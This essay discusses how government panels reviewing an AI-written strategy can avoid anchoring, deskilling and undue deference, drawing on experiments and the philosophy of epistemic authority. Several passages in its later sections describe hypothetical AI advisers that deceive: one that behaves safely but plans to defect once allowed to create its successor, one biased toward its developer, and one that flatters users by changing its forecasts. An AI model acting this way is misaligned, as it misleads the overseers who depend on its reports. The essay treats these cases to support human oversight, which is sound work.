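The most obvious shared cue is the machine's answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen gave people the file of a defendant awaiting trial and asked for a decision. Some people also saw an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in those decisions. These participants had *anchored* on the score, meaning that they started from it and didn't adjust enough.

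Anchoring is especially bad for a panel because everyone anchors on the same number. Suppose nine reviewers of the halt plan would have put the chance of a self-designing model at 10 per cent on average. If they read the system's estimate of 30 per cent first and each moves halfway towards it, their average becomes 20 per cent. Adding nine more reviewers who read the same page would not correct this, because they would also average 20 per cent.

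There is a standard formula for how much a shared influence costs when a panel averages its estimates. If each estimate is equally noisy and any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of ρ, then *n* reviewers are worth this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, nine reviewers are equivalent to 9/5, or 1.8, independent reviewers. A panel of a thousand would be equivalent to slightly fewer than two.

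Reviewers can also share errors by using the same AI assistant to check the plan. If all nine ask it whether companies can rent computing power abroad, and its information is a year old, the same outdated answer ends up in all their notes. The assistant may even be a copy of the system that wrote the plan. This already happens in AI research. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that his colleagues increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world" and that he himself barely looks at raw code any more. Another OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, wrote that there was no choice but to have a second copy of OpenAI's model Astra read the first copy's output. He thought people had still been reading the code about one model generation earlier.

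*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, objects that users of an AI agent have to get their own work done with it while also judging whether its steps are accurate and safe and what they might lead to. The paper argues that putting a person in the loop achieves little unless they can see what is happening independently of the agent. A panel member who learns about the plan only through an assistant is in the same position. Switching to another company's assistant should help somewhat, though the leading models in Machidon and colleagues' study gave reasons more like one another's than like people's.

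A senior colleague can have the same effect as a machine. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged which of three lines matched a fourth in length after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. They went along with the actors about a third of the time, although the right answer was obvious. They conformed far less often when even one actor answered correctly.

Most of Asch's participants knew the group was wrong, but panel members are often unsure of the answer, so experiments on estimates are closer to their situation. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 people factual questions and let them revise their answers over five rounds. When people could see others' answers, their estimates drew closer together and they became more confident, but the group's average did not get more accurate.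 A minister would have been wrong to take the narrow range of answers as a sign of accuracy.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) got a more encouraging result in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*. When everyone in a network had equal influence, exchanging estimates made the group's average more accurate even as the estimates became more alike. The likely reason is that people who were badly wrong revised more than people who were nearly right. When one central person influenced everyone else, the group was more likely to become less accurate. Discussion therefore need not harm a panel, but it is riskier when everyone defers to the same person, as many committees do with an eminent chair. The experiments used questions with known answers, and participants had no careers at stake. On a real panel, a junior economist who may need a reference from the chair has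 a further reason to agree.

Reviewers who never meet, and who never see the machine's answer, can still share an error if they trained in the same way. Nine economists who learned from the same textbooks that firms move slowly may all accept that companies will stay during a halt. Nineteenth-century physicists shared an error of this kind about the aether. A language model also learns from what the same economists have published, so if the literature on relocation is wrong, the model and the economists may make the same mistake, and each will seem to confirm the other. None of the experiments above measures the size of this effect.

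### Bainbridge's argument about practice

So far each reviewer's own skill has stayed at 70 per cent, but it may fall if reviewers work beside a capable AI for years. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, made the classic argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate a process because they think human operators are unreliable, then leave those operators to watch the system and take over when it fails. But people keep a skill by using it, and operators who only watch get little practice. Since they take over only when something unusual has gone wrong, they need to be more skilled than the old manual operators, but they will probably be less skilled.

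Bainbridge also noticed that an automated plant can work well for years because its supervisors learned their trade by running it by hand. Their successors won't have had that chance. She concluded that the most reliable systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

The argument fits strategy quite well. Economists learn to doubt relocation estimates by making some and finding out that they were wrong. If a ministry's AI makes all the estimates, the economist on the panel will still have to doubt them, but with less experience to draw on. A plant operator may have minutes to respond, while a panel has weeks. In that time it can look up facts, but it probably can't gain the judgement that comes from years of work.

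### What happened to doctors

Medicine has the most direct evidence on whether experts lose a skill after working with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The researchers compared examinations that doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those they performed without AI in the three months after.

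The study covered 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors. In unaided examinations, they found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) 28.4 per cent of the time before the AI arrived and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The fall was six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. But the researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so the season or a change in the kind of patients could explain some of the difference.

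*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss. The researchers followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies before the clinics introduced the AI, while they used it, and after they removed it. They measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, which is a rougher measure than counting adenomas.

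| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Their detection rate afterwards looks higher than at the start, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor performed each examination. The three doctors with the lowest rates at the start performed few examinations in the last phase, so they pulled the average down less. The experienced doctors hardly changed. Between the first phase and the last, six of the 13 got worse, five got better and two stayed the same, which is about what one would expect from chance.

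The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. Their study also can't rule out a moderate loss. The margin of error allows a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent for experienced doctors, close to the Polish figure, and from 31.9 to about 27 per cent for inexperienced doctors.

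A standing panel would be more like the Polish doctors, because its members would keep using AI between reviews. If they suddenly had to judge a plan without it, perhaps because someone suspected a serious fault in the system, they would have no time to regain any unaided skill they had lost. But judging how companies respond to a ban is slow and rare, whereas spotting a polyp is a quick visual task that a doctor repeats hundreds of times a year. Skill at judging such responses could fade faster for lack of practice, or more slowly because it depends less on habit, and neither colonoscopy study can show which.

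### Learning a skill with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI stops people from acquiring a skill in the first place. They asked 52 software engineers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python package that helps a program do several things at once. None of them had used it before. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and was told to work as fast as possible. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the full solution on request. All 52 then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

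The engineers with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67 per cent. The AI group was only about two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance. According to Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers ran the study, the gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the part of programming most like review. The engineers without AI had made more mistakes during the tasks and had to fix them on their own. Shen and Tamkin think this is how those engineers learned.

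Quiz scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. The four who had it write everything averaged 39 per cent. The seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 per cent, nearly as high as the people without AI. Two engineers who had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86 per cent. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions.

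The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it can't show what the engineers would have known a month later. But the result may not be limited to beginners. More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, according to the paper's figures, though Anthropic describes them as mostly junior. The participants were new to Trio, as most panel members would be new to the subject of a frontier halt.

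Other experiments have found conflicting effects of AI on learning overall. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises one by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests. Those who had used an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants in total, AI help improved people's immediate work but lowered their later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. Results were more consistent for the kind of help people requested, as those who asked for explanations or hints tended to keep what they had learned, while those who asked for finished work tended not to. An AI adviser that gives a panel a complete strategy is providing finished work.

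*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) is the best-known study of this kind and one of the weakest. Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools, while scalp sensors recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT users showed weaker connections between brain regions, remembered less of what they had written and felt less that the essays were their own. Bodkin and colleagues cite the study as evidence that relying on language models reduces mental engagement.

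Critics object that the sample was small and that the paper attracted enormous attention before peer review. The claim about lasting effects is especially weak because it depends on a fourth session, in which people swapped tools, and only 18 of them came back for it. By then, those who had been writing without help had also had more practice at it. Weaker connections may just mean that the task took less effort, and people can be expected to remember less of a text they didn't write. The study doesn't show that AI damages anyone's ability to think, but it gives some reason to expect that a reviewer who has AI draft her assessment will remember less of it when a minister asks her about it.

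### A threshold for understanding

If reviewers' understanding can fade, a government needs to know how much of it they must keep. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a minimum called the *Cognitive Integrity Threshold*. They argue that a person below it can still approve or reject what the AI produces but no longer understands enough for the approval to mean anything.

Reviewers above the threshold have three abilities. In the halt example, they might look like this:

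- *Verification*: the economist can find a weak step in a fluent argument. She notices, for instance, that the evidence for companies staying put comes from a year when nobody abroad had chips to rent.
- *Reconstruction*: she can rebuild the reasoning without AI and under time pressure, including why the plan needs six months rather than three.
- *Boundary awareness*: she can tell when the panel shouldn't reach a verdict at all, because the file contains nothing about foreign data centres.

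Lin and colleagues say that strength in one of these can't make up for the lack of another. They don't require reviewers to be able to do the AI's whole job. For example, a software engineer can forget a command's exact spelling as long as she still understands how the program might fail.

The threshold also differs from automation bias, which concerns how people behave in a particular decision. Someone may question every recommendation today and still lose the knowledge needed to question them well. Lin and colleagues argue that a more accurate AI would not remove the problem, because a system that seldom fails gives people few chances to practise and few signs that they have fallen behind. Bainbridge made much the same point about industrial plants.

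They believe that oversight often collapses suddenly. The AI makes up for what people no longer know, so everything looks normal until something unusual happens and nobody can work out which assumption failed. This is plausible, but they offer no data. The jury theorem suggests another way oversight could collapse suddenly, even if each person's understanding declines smoothly. If nine independent reviewers each catch a flaw 60 per cent of the time, a majority catches it 73 per cent of the time. If each reviewer's rate falls to 40 per cent, the majority's rate falls to 27 per cent. The majority's rate falls more than twice as far as each reviewer's, and the drop is steeper for larger panels.

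Lin and colleagues give no number for the threshold, and they leave it to future research to define the necessary understanding more precisely. They suggest ways to test people without AI, but none for people who review strategy. Software engineers could diagnose planted bugs, and doctors could review patients' charts with errors inserted.

To find a real threshold, researchers would have to measure reviewers' unaided understanding, record how often reviewers at each level catch serious flaws, and look for a point where the rate drops. A hospital has enough patient charts to try this. A government has few past strategies with agreed flaws, and its reviewers may remember how those strategies turned out. It could still set a pass mark by deciding how much ignorance to tolerate, but it would have no evidence that oversight fails just below that mark.

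Comprehension audits are the most developed attempt at such a test. Bodkin and colleagues illustrate their grading with an invented team whose software automatically promotes the best version of a model. The team leader describes the design well in general terms and says that unfinished runs don't count. When the auditor asks to see where the code excludes them, a colleague finds that the code instead fills in their missing scores with the median of the other runs' scores. The team fails because nobody knows whether an unfinished run has ever won.

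In a proposed trial of the audits, separate auditors would have to give the same grades at least 90 per cent of the time. Meeting that threshold would show that auditors can grade understanding consistently, but not that people who pass are better at catching flaws. In another invented case, an engineer passes despite a faulty analysis, because he understands what he did and can discuss the fault when the auditor raises it.

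### Where new reviewers would come from

Today's experts learned much of their judgement in junior jobs. A young economist at a ministry compiles tables, checks references and writes first drafts that a senior colleague heavily criticises. An AI can already do much of this work, and a ministry that wants to save money has little reason to pay people to do it more slowly.

The resulting shortage could take a long time to appear. Suppose a country has 200 economists who can judge a claim about relocation, with ages spread evenly over a 30-year career, so about seven retire each year. Training a new one takes ten years. If ministries stop hiring juniors now, the people already in training will replace those who retire and keep the number at 200 for ten years, after which it will start to fall. If the government notices when the number reaches 150 and starts hiring immediately, the first new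 experts will be ready ten years later, when only about 83 economists are left. These numbers are invented too, but any profession with long training has the same kind of delay.

Universities would still produce economists, and other employers might still train them. Juniors could also learn by reviewing the AI's work instead of doing their own, though a novice probably wouldn't know what to look for. The Norwegian trial is slightly reassuring because its inexperienced doctors were no worse after a period with AI, but they were no better either. While they had the AI, a supervisor looking at their results would have thought they had improved.

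AI might also teach young economists better than the old junior job did. The experiments on learning suggest that an economist who asks it why companies stay or leave, and then makes her own estimate, could learn faster than one who spends a year formatting tables. But her ministry would have to give her time for this, and it mostly wants the estimate quickly, which favours delegation, since the engineers who delegated everything to the AI in Shen and Tamkin's experiment finished first.

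## When deferring to an AI is reasonable

If an AI system is right more often than the experts who review it, a reviewer who only wants to be right seems to have a good reason to just agree with it. In several of the experiments on AI advice, people would have scored higher by copying the machine.

But a reviewer also has to tell the cabinet something it doesn't already know. Suppose the system answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and the panel's economist answers 70, and their errors are independent. They will agree on about 66 questions and both be wrong on 3 of them. They will disagree on the other 34, and the system will be wrong on 7 of those. If the economist reports her own answers, the cabinet learns that the system has a 4.5 per cent chance of being wrong when she agrees with it and a 21 per cent chance when she doesn't. If she copies the system, the cabinet gets 100 agreements,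 each with a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. Copying makes her answers more accurate but gives the cabinet no information beyond what the system already provided.

She may therefore do well to defer to the system when forming her own belief, but not when writing her review. To keep the two separate, she could give the cabinet her own answer first, then add what she believes after seeing the system's. Philosophers have long asked what people should believe after hearing from a human expert. They call someone whose word deserves this kind of trust an *epistemic authority*, an authority on what to believe. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports that Rico Hauswald argues an AI can be one in a functional sense, because people stand in much the same relation to it as to a human authority.

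### Replacing one's own reasons

On the *pre-emption view*, an authority's belief replaces a person's own reasons for believing something. Zagzebski (2014) defends this view in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, adapting it from Joseph Raz's work on political authority. It applies when someone conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out herself. She still has her own reasons, but she doesn't weigh them against the authority's belief, just as a driver in a hurry doesn't weigh her hurry against a red light. Zagzebski allows that a satellite navigation system can be an authority, so the view could cover an AI adviser.

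The main argument for deferring to an AI is Raz's track-record argument, which Lackey (2018) quotes at length and then attacks in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. Suppose an economist would get 70 questions right on her own, and an AI system would get 90 of the same questions right. If she makes up her own mind, giving the system's answers some extra weight, and keeps her own answer in a random third of their disagreements, she will get about 83 right. That is more than she would get alone, but fewer than if she had copied the system's answers.

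According to Lackey, Zagzebski supports the argument with studies of rats. If a light flashes green 75 per cent of the time and red otherwise, people tend to guess green about 75 per cent of the time, which makes them right only 62.5 per cent of the time. Rats always choose green and are right 75 per cent of the time.

In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends pre-emption with a different argument. An expert has normally considered all the evidence a layperson has, and has weighed it better. If the layperson then adds her own evidence to the expert's verdict, she may count it twice or weigh it badly, and either mistake moves her away from the answer she has most reason to trust. Grundmann limits this argument to cases where the layperson has no reason to think that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert's judgement rests on reasons from outside the expert's field,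 or that the evidence allows more than one rational answer.

In the halt example, the engineer's own records suggest a 10 per cent chance of a model that designs its successor, while the system's forecast is 30 per cent. If the system has seen all her records and is a proven expert on such forecasts, under pre-emption she should believe 30 per cent and disregard her own estimate. If her records are private, the first condition fails and she may use them. The value judgement fails the third condition, since reasonable people can weigh a delay to medical research differently.

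### Adding the machine's answer to one's own reasons

Lackey instead holds the *total-evidence view*, on which an expert's word is one more piece of evidence, perhaps a very strong one, to weigh with everything else. She compares experts to witnesses at a trial. Jurors hear experts from both sides and have to evaluate all the evidence, which would be pointless if each expert's word replaced the jurors' own reasons.

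Several of her objections to pre-emption matter for a panel. If a cabinet has two AI advisers that disagree, the view gives it no obvious way to choose between them. Someone who relies on an authority also has no need to collect other evidence, so if the panel discovers after three years that the system was badly wrong about relocation, it may have nothing else to go on. Someone who has set aside all other reasons also seems unable to reject an absurd claim, such as a doctor's advice to take 4,000 pills an hour.

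Grundmann replies that pre-emption covers only reasons from within the expert's field. A layperson can still reject a claim because it contradicts itself, because most other experts deny it, or because it conflicts with another discipline. He denies that seeming absurd is enough to reject a claim. Most people expect that adding 12 metres to a rope tied tightly around the equator would leave almost no gap between rope and ground, but the gap would be 1.9 metres all the way round. A strategy could likewise seem absurd to a panel and still be right.

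Lackey also thinks the track-record argument fails on its own terms, because a person would do even better by following the authority except when she knows it is wrong. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, answers that a layperson can rarely know this. Following the expert except when she feels certain is no better, since laypeople are often certain and mistaken, sometimes because they know so little about the subject. This warning is fair to the ethicist who dislikes the 30 per cent forecast, but less so to the engineer.

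*Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) describes a debate that is still open, but the two views differ less in practice than they seem to. What matters most is whether the engineer has information that the system lacks. If she gives the system's forecast of 30 per cent four times the weight of her own 10 per cent, she arrives at (4 × 30 + 10) / 5 = 26 per cent. This is sensible if her figure comes from records the system didn't have. If the system has already used those records well, she should give her own figure no weight, and a follower of the total-evidence view should agree.

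One of Lackey's examples supports her view of what experts are for, whatever one thinks about pre-emption. Matilda, a cancer specialist, has a day off when a patient's scans arrive. A very competent colleague looks at them and tells her only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer, which she passes on to the patient. She may well know that the diagnosis is right, but Lackey thinks she is in no position to assert it as an expert, because she can't answer questions about it. A panel member who endorses the 30 per cent forecast only because the system produced it is in the same position, and couldn't tell a minister why the figure isn't 15 per cent.

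### AI outputs as contributory reasons

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) applies the total-evidence view to AI. He accepts that some systems could count as authorities, but thinks the usual objections to pre-emption are stronger for them. Users may assume that a system with an excellent record has already considered whatever they know. Many systems also don't give reasons that would let people reconstruct the argument. So Lange thinks people should treat AI outputs as *contributory reasons* and combine them with their own reasons.

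The rule he proposes is fairly concrete. A user should withhold or reconsider deference in any of four situations, and otherwise defer. In the halt example they would look like this:

- *Domain mismatch*: nobody has validated the system on halts to AI training.
- *Reliability undermining*: its past plans have repeatedly underestimated how fast companies move.
- *Conflicting authority*: an equally reliable adviser, human or AI, expects the companies to leave.
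- *Novel evidence*: the economist knows about a new data centre abroad that the system has plausibly not considered.

Lange claims three advantages. The first is that experts keep their skills because they have to stay alert for these four situations. This seems optimistic for the reason Bainbridge gave about plant operators. If the system is good, the situations will be rare, and reviewers will mostly practise agreeing with it.

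The account also gives a reason for human oversight that doesn't depend on morality or politics, since somebody has to notice when the system is outside its domain or missing evidence. This reason holds as long as people notice real problems more often than they imagine false ones, but it would no longer hold if another machine were better at noticing them.

The most convincing point is the third, that the account explains why distrust of AI can be rational. A minister can reasonably refuse to follow a system with no relevant record, because she doesn't yet have good reason to trust it.

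Lange, writing about systems of 2025 or earlier, concluded that few would easily qualify as authorities. He requires sustained accuracy in the domain, continuing checks on reliability and some means for users to notice failures. Systems have improved a great deal since, but greater capability alone doesn't meet those requirements. His point that AI systems show no hesitation or accessible reasoning looks dated, since many now write out their reasoning at length. This may not help much, though. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that visible step-by-step reasoning can make a system seem intellectually superior and encourage people to defer to it.

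### The principle of epistemic heed

Nick Bostrom proposed that people should defer to a future superintelligence whenever feasible, because on most topics its beliefs would probably be truer than theirs. Some philosophers worry that people who did this would lose their practical wisdom, which develops only through making decisions. Under the *principle of epistemic heed*, which is meant to satisfy both sides, people should use their own reason as far as they can while paying careful attention to the superintelligence's advice.

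A reviewer would reach her own view of the halt, then study the system's answer and the reasoning behind it. If the two differed, she would take seriously the system's advantages, such as the amount of data it can handle, and try to find her own mistake. She would tend to follow its advice when the system was clearly superior.

The obvious objection is that her effort is wasted if the system is right anyway. Defenders of the principle reply that people still walk to places they could reach faster by car, because walking is good for them. That is a decent reason for an individual to think for herself, but a government doesn't appoint a panel to benefit its members. The better reason for a government to want their reasoning is that the system may be wrong. The principle sets this possibility aside by assuming a perfect superintelligence that poses no danger. No government has such an adviser,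 which is why panels need advice on how to spot mistakes.

### When the reviewer and the machine disagree

Suppose the system forecasts that companies will stay during the halt and the economist expects them to leave. Under Lange's rule, she shouldn't defer, because nobody has tested the system on halts, but that leaves open what she should conclude. Under the principle of epistemic heed, she should take the system's superiority seriously, but the principle doesn't explain how to establish that superiority, and neither it nor Lange's rule specifies how much weight to give each opinion.

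A more useful approach starts from her record in past disagreements. In the earlier example, she disagreed with the system on 34 questions and was right on 7. Suppose that on 8 of the 34 she knew a relevant fact that the system lacked, and she was right on 5 of those. On the other 26 she only had a different opinion, and was right on 2. If she keeps her answer in the first group and copies the system's in the second, she gets 5 + 24 = 29 of the disagreements right. Adding the 63 questions that both got right brings her total to 92, compared with the system's 90.

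Raz's argument works against a reviewer who overrules the system at random, but not against one who can tell when to overrule it. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about an AI agent that rejects one of its own beliefs when it assesses its reasoning. If the assessment is generally reliable and the agent can't tell when it is mistaken, the agent should normally follow it. But if the agent has signs that reliably separate good reasoning from bad, even among the rejected conclusions, deferring automatically would keep it from using a real ability. For the economist, knowing about an unreported data centre is such a sign, but feeling sure is not.

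She can also give the system her fact and ask again, as Lange suggests. If it changes its forecast and explains how the data centre affects relocation, the disagreement may disappear. But she should ask without revealing which answer she wants, because a system that flatters its users might change its forecast just to agree with her.

The plan has to give the economist something to argue with. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) lists three things that a record of a decision needs before anyone can contest it: the alternatives, the confidence behind the choice, and the condition that should change it. In a halt plan, the system could state that it considered a licensing scheme, gives an 80 per cent chance of the companies staying, and would withdraw the recommendation if two of them leased computing power abroad. The economist could then look for those leases. Without such a condition, she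 can't tell whether the system considered relocation or just assumed the companies would stay.

### Recognising an authority nobody can check

Both views depend on knowing who the authorities are. Reviewers usually judge this from a track record, but expertise may be narrower than its subject suggests. Grundmann's example is an astronomer who can predict a comet's return far better than a layperson, but is no better at seeing that the comet is there when it appears in the night sky. Her expertise is limited to a method and the evidence that method uses.

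An AI adviser might be excellent at forecasting how fast models improve, because it has years of test results to learn from. A good record on that question gives the panel little reason to trust its prediction of whether an AI company's board will defy a government. Both questions are about AI companies, but the board's decision depends on the directors' loyalties, their lawyers and what they think their rivals will do.

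A system with unknown aims is a harder problem, because those aims may lead it to withhold the truth even when it has the correct answer. Lackey's later paper, *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, discusses the same problem with human experts. Hexsel retells one of its cases, in which a doctor abused thousands of patients over 30 years. Such a doctor assures a worried patient that the procedure is standard. If she lets his word replace her own reasons, she has to ignore her evidence that something is wrong.

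Hexsel replies that pre-emption concerns what an expert believes, and this doctor doesn't believe what he is telling her. That may answer the objection to the theory, but it doesn't help a panel much, because before deferring the panel would have to know that the system's output reflects its best estimate. Nobody can currently confirm that for an AI adviser on a question like the halt.

Good behaviour so far isn't enough to make deferring to an AI reasonable. *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* describes a hypothetical system that carries out six-month tasks safely but intends to defect once people let it create its own successor. According to the essay, this intention might be detectable, but a panel couldn't assume that anyone had detected it.

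People do delegate to agents who don't fully share their aims. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, give the example of a financial adviser whose fees the client would rather not pay, and work out when this kind of delegation is rational. They first suppose that the person and the AI have the same values. She should then be willing to delegate every possible decision only if she *totally trusts* the AI's beliefs. For any quantity X and any level t, this means:

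E(X | the AI expects X to be at least t) ≥ t

Here E is the person's own expectation. If a minister learns that the system expects a halt to save at least 1,000 lives, she must then expect at least that many herself, and the same must hold for every other quantity the system could estimate. If the system's values may differ from hers, delegating everything to it also requires its values to be almost perfectly aligned with hers. Herrmann and colleagues think people can rarely meet these conditions in practice.

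Delegating a decision to an AI requires much less when the government knows what the AI's bias is and where it applies. Suppose 20 data centres each contain one hidden training run, and officials working alone would find 10 of them. An AI would find 80 per cent of the runs it looks for but never looks at the two sites its developer owns, so it would find about 14. The government should use the AI and send its own inspectors to those two sites. If it asked the AI whether to order the halt at all, the developer's interest could affect the whole answer, and nobody would know by how much.

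Herrmann and colleagues add that an AI's wider abilities can change which problems come up, since it has options that people lack. Its track record on the problems officials face today may therefore not cover the ones that arise once they delegate to it.

### Taking moral views on trust

Most people would take a chemist's word for the boiling point of benzene, but many would find it odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a very good philosopher said so.

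One explanation is that a person who takes a moral view on trust lacks understanding. Suppose someone returns a lost wallet only because an app told her to. She has done the right thing, but she deserves less credit than someone who saw why the owner should have it back, and she may not know what to do if she later finds a lost phone. Ernest Sosa accepts that second-hand knowledge is still knowledge, even on questions of value, but thinks people have reason to want first-hand knowledge.

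A government's moral credit matters less than its ability to handle the next case. A cabinet that accepts the system's conclusion that the lower danger is worth the delay won't know whether the delay would still be worth it if it doubled, or if it fell entirely on patients with one rare disease. The cabinet would have to ask the system again each time.

Zagzebski, on the other side, argues that authority can justify a moral belief just as it can any other belief. She agrees that testimony can't supply moral understanding, although other people can help someone towards it. Paulina Sliwa, whom Lackey quotes, thinks moral advice is useful because it lets people stop reflecting. Someone whose judgement is biased may talk herself out of good advice if she keeps reflecting. Lackey imagines that she is bad at recognising sexism and has a colleague who is very good at recognising it. She would do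 better to take the colleague's word than to weigh it against her own unreliable opinions. Similarly, a minister with shares in an AI company might do well to leave the value judgement about the halt to somebody else.

This is a strong case for deferring to the colleague but a weaker one for deferring to an AI, because somebody first has to establish that the AI is good at moral judgement, and moral questions have no agreed answers to check it against. Lackey quotes Sarah McGrath making the same point about human moral experts. The AI's developer might also have the same conflict of interest as the minister.

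So the two sides can disagree about moral testimony in general and still agree that a panel shouldn't defer on this value judgement now. If someone found a convincing way to test moral judgement, Zagzebski's argument would allow deference, but people who care about understanding would still object.

A panel can learn a lot from an AI's moral advice without deferring to it. If the system points out that inspectors will read employees' private messages, an ethicist on the panel can see for herself why that matters, and then she no longer has to rely on the system for the point.

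### Which conditions a government can verify

These arguments suggest five conditions for reasonable deference on part of a strategy.

| Condition | Can a government verify it today? |
|---|---|
| The system has a good record on questions of the same kind, including those on which reviewers disagreed with it | Yes for many short-term forecasts, no for halts |
| It has taken account of what the reviewers know | Largely, by giving it their evidence and asking again |
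| The question has only one reasonable answer | Usually, by examining the question |
| Neither its aims nor its developer's interests distort the answer | Only in part, because tests can reveal a bias but can't rule one out |
| Someone would notice a mistake in time to correct it | Yes for small, reversible steps |

A forecast of how many inspectors the ministry will have hired by March could meet all five well enough. The developer has little reason to distort it, the system can build a record on similar forecasts, and everyone will know the answer in March. Deferring to the system on this forecast would give the panel more time for harder questions. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* similarly considers deferring task by task, with people keeping strategic choices until later systems can make them well.

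The case for deferring to the 30 per cent forecast is weaker. It concerns an event with no close precedent, the developer has a stake in it, and a government that waits to see whether it was right may find out too late. The engineer can use the forecast as evidence, but shouldn't replace her own figure with it. The claim that companies will stay has the same problems, and if the halt drives them abroad, ending it may not bring them back. The value judgement fails the third condition regardless of the system's record.

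If the panel refuses to defer to the system on relocation, its own answer may still be poor. No economist has a track record on halts either, so an economist who overrules the system should tell the cabinet how much of her answer is evidence and how much is a guess.

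## Procedures that protect independent judgement

A government can change its review procedures more quickly than it can improve its reviewers' judgement. It can decide what reviewers see first, when they talk to one another, and how to find out whether they are really checking the AI's work. Researchers have tested several such procedures, mostly on short questions with known answers. The gains tend to be modest, and nearly every procedure takes up more of the panel's time.

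### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

In *commit-first review*, the engineer on the halt panel submits her own estimate of the chance that a model will be able to design its successor, say 10 per cent, before she opens the plan and reads the system's estimate of 30 per cent. This addresses anchoring, because she can't start from a figure she hasn't seen. Psychologists call such devices *cognitive forcing functions* because they interrupt the habit of accepting advice automatically. Other forcing functions make people wait for the advice, or show it only if they ask.

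*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested forcing functions with 199 people, who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals and choose a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave them advice and an explanation, but picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time.

| Share who found the right ingredient | No AI | Advice and explanation | Advice with a forcing function |
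|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions with wrong advice | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing functions cut the share of people who followed wrong advice from 64 to 48 per cent, and more than tripled the share who found the right ingredient in spite of it. People who had no AI still did much better than either group when the advice was wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that forcing functions made people less accurate when the advice was right, at about 67 per cent compared with about 72 per cent for people who simply saw the advice. The forcing functions did not differ significantly from one another, so there is no reason from this experiment to prefer deciding first to a compulsory wait.

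Later evidence is less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises a test with 373 participants in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias from AI advice about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, everyone also answered before talking to the model but still moved a long way towards its answer.

Commit-first review may not stop reviewers from deferring to the AI later, but it does record what they thought before they saw its answer. If five of seven experts wrote down about 10 per cent and all seven later endorsed the AI's 30, the cabinet can ask the five what changed their minds. A reviewer who had only ever seen the 30 per cent couldn't say what she would have thought without it.

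The main drawback is the effort required. Nobody can rebuild a whole national strategy before reading it, so the panel would have to choose a few claims on which the decision depends. Someone who hasn't seen the plan's conclusions also has to write the questions, or the questions will reveal those conclusions. A reviewer who has put a bad estimate in writing may then defend it out of pride. People may also dislike the procedure. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) reports that users gave the lowest ratings to the forcing functions that worked best, although in Buçinca and colleagues' figures the average gap was small (3.62 against 3.78 out of 5 for wanting to use the system often).

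Asking the system for a fuller explanation may not give a ministry the same protection. In five studies with 731 participants, which *AI Watchdog* also summarises, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. That may be the case for the number of companies in the halt plan, but it is unlikely for the forecast.

### Private verdicts before discussion

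The Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, protects reviewers from social pressure. Each expert answers in private and gives reasons. A coordinator then sends everyone an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers. They repeat this for two or three rounds. Because nobody knows who made which argument, a junior economist can disagree with an eminent chair or change her mind without losing face.

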